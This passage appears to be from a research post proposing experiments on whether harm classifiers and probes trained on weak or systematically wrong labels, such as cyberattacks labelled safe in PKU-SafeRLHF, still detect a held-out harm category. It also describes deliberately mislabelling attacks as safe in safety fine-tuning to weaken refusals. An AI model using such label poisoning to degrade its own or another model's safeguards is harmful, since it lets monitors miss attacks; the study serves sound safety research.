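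This could help the team if the classifier correctly predicts that the strong model can recognise cyberattacks, but the classifier would have to work on subjects it was not trained on. Lang and colleagues trained it on one set of science questions, and its AUROC was 0.89 on another set but only 0.48 on maths problems, slightly worse than guessing. Adjusting the weak labels would not correct the label of a missed attack either. The adjusted label is 90% the original and 10% an average over similar examples, so a harm label of 0 can rise to at most 0.1. Lang and colleagues tested the method on question answering, not on harm.

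None of these studies trains a weak teacher on some harms, uses it to label text about a held-out harm, and then tests a student trained on those labels on the held-out harm. None of them makes a teacher label one harm category safe every time, either. The linear model's predictions for weak labels are therefore still untested.

### An experiment to decide between the three views

Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could start with PKU-SafeRLHF, since it has labels for 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) already uses it with simulated label errors. For this test, researchers would need to relabel the texts carefully, remove those that belong to more than one category, and write harmless texts that match the harmful ones in subject and wording.

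They would then choose a target category, such as cyberattacks, and set aside several hundred harmful texts and their harmless matches for testing. For training, they would prepare five versions of the data, all with the same number of texts and the same harmless security questions:

- cyberattacks with correct labels
- no cyberattacks
- 20% random errors in every category
- every cyberattack labelled safe
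- correct labels for cyberattacks, with the same number of missed harmful texts as in the previous version spread evenly over the other categories

The last version would show whether a drop comes from the number of errors or from their concentration in one category. The researchers would repeat the experiment with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 other harm categories in the training data, and with each of the 19 categories as the target. The full experiment would take 475 training runs for each type of detector. This is feasible for linear probes, but fine-tuning would have to be limited to a few target categories.

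The researchers should also include labels from a real weak model trained on every category except the target. Its errors would probably fall somewhere between random and systematic, and comparing its labels with the correct ones would show how systematic they are. The researchers should calculate the performance gap recovered for the target category alone.

The table shows what each view predicts for a linear probe's AUROC on the target. The ceiling is the score of a probe of the same type trained on correct labels for the target category.

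| Cyberattacks in training | One harm direction | Separate directions | Shared core with category parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | At the ceiling, even with one other category | 0.5, even with 16 other categories | Rises with more categories, then levels off below the ceiling |
| 20% random errors | Near the ceiling with about 2.8 times as many labels | The same | The same |
| Always labelled safe | At the ceiling | Below 0.5 | Lower than when absent, and below 0.5 if there are enough mislabelled attacks |

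Researchers can't use random label errors to distinguish the views, but they can use them to check whether they have enough labels. Deliberately labelling cyberattacks as safe is a more sensitive test than leaving them out of training. With a = 2 and b = 1, a probe trained without cyberattacks scores 0.91, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.92 for a model with a single direction. If half of the texts labelled safe are cyberattacks, the scores are 0.79 and 0.92.

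Matched harmless texts are essential because, even in a model with one harm direction, a probe trained on attacks mislabelled as harmless could learn that computer security is a safe subject. It would then give lower scores to both attacks and legitimate security questions. Its ranking of the two would barely change, but a fixed threshold would miss more attacks.

A fine-tuned classifier could even learn to flag harm except when it involves computers. Its AUROC on cyberattacks might then fall to about 0.5, or chance, even if the original model had a single harm direction. To check for this, the researchers should train probes on the original model with the same labels. If the probes still rank cyberattacks above harmless examples and the classifier doesn't, the classifier has learned the exception from its labels, and its failure isn't evidence that the original model has separate directions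 for cyberattacks and other harms.

Labelling attacks as safe in a safety fine-tune means training the model to imitate helpful answers to cyberattack requests. This should also weaken its refusals of fraud and hate speech if the model has one harm direction and refusals depend on it, but should weaken only its refusals of cyberattack requests if each harm has its own direction. The researchers would again need a model whose earlier safety training never covered the target category, and would also need to measure over-refusal.
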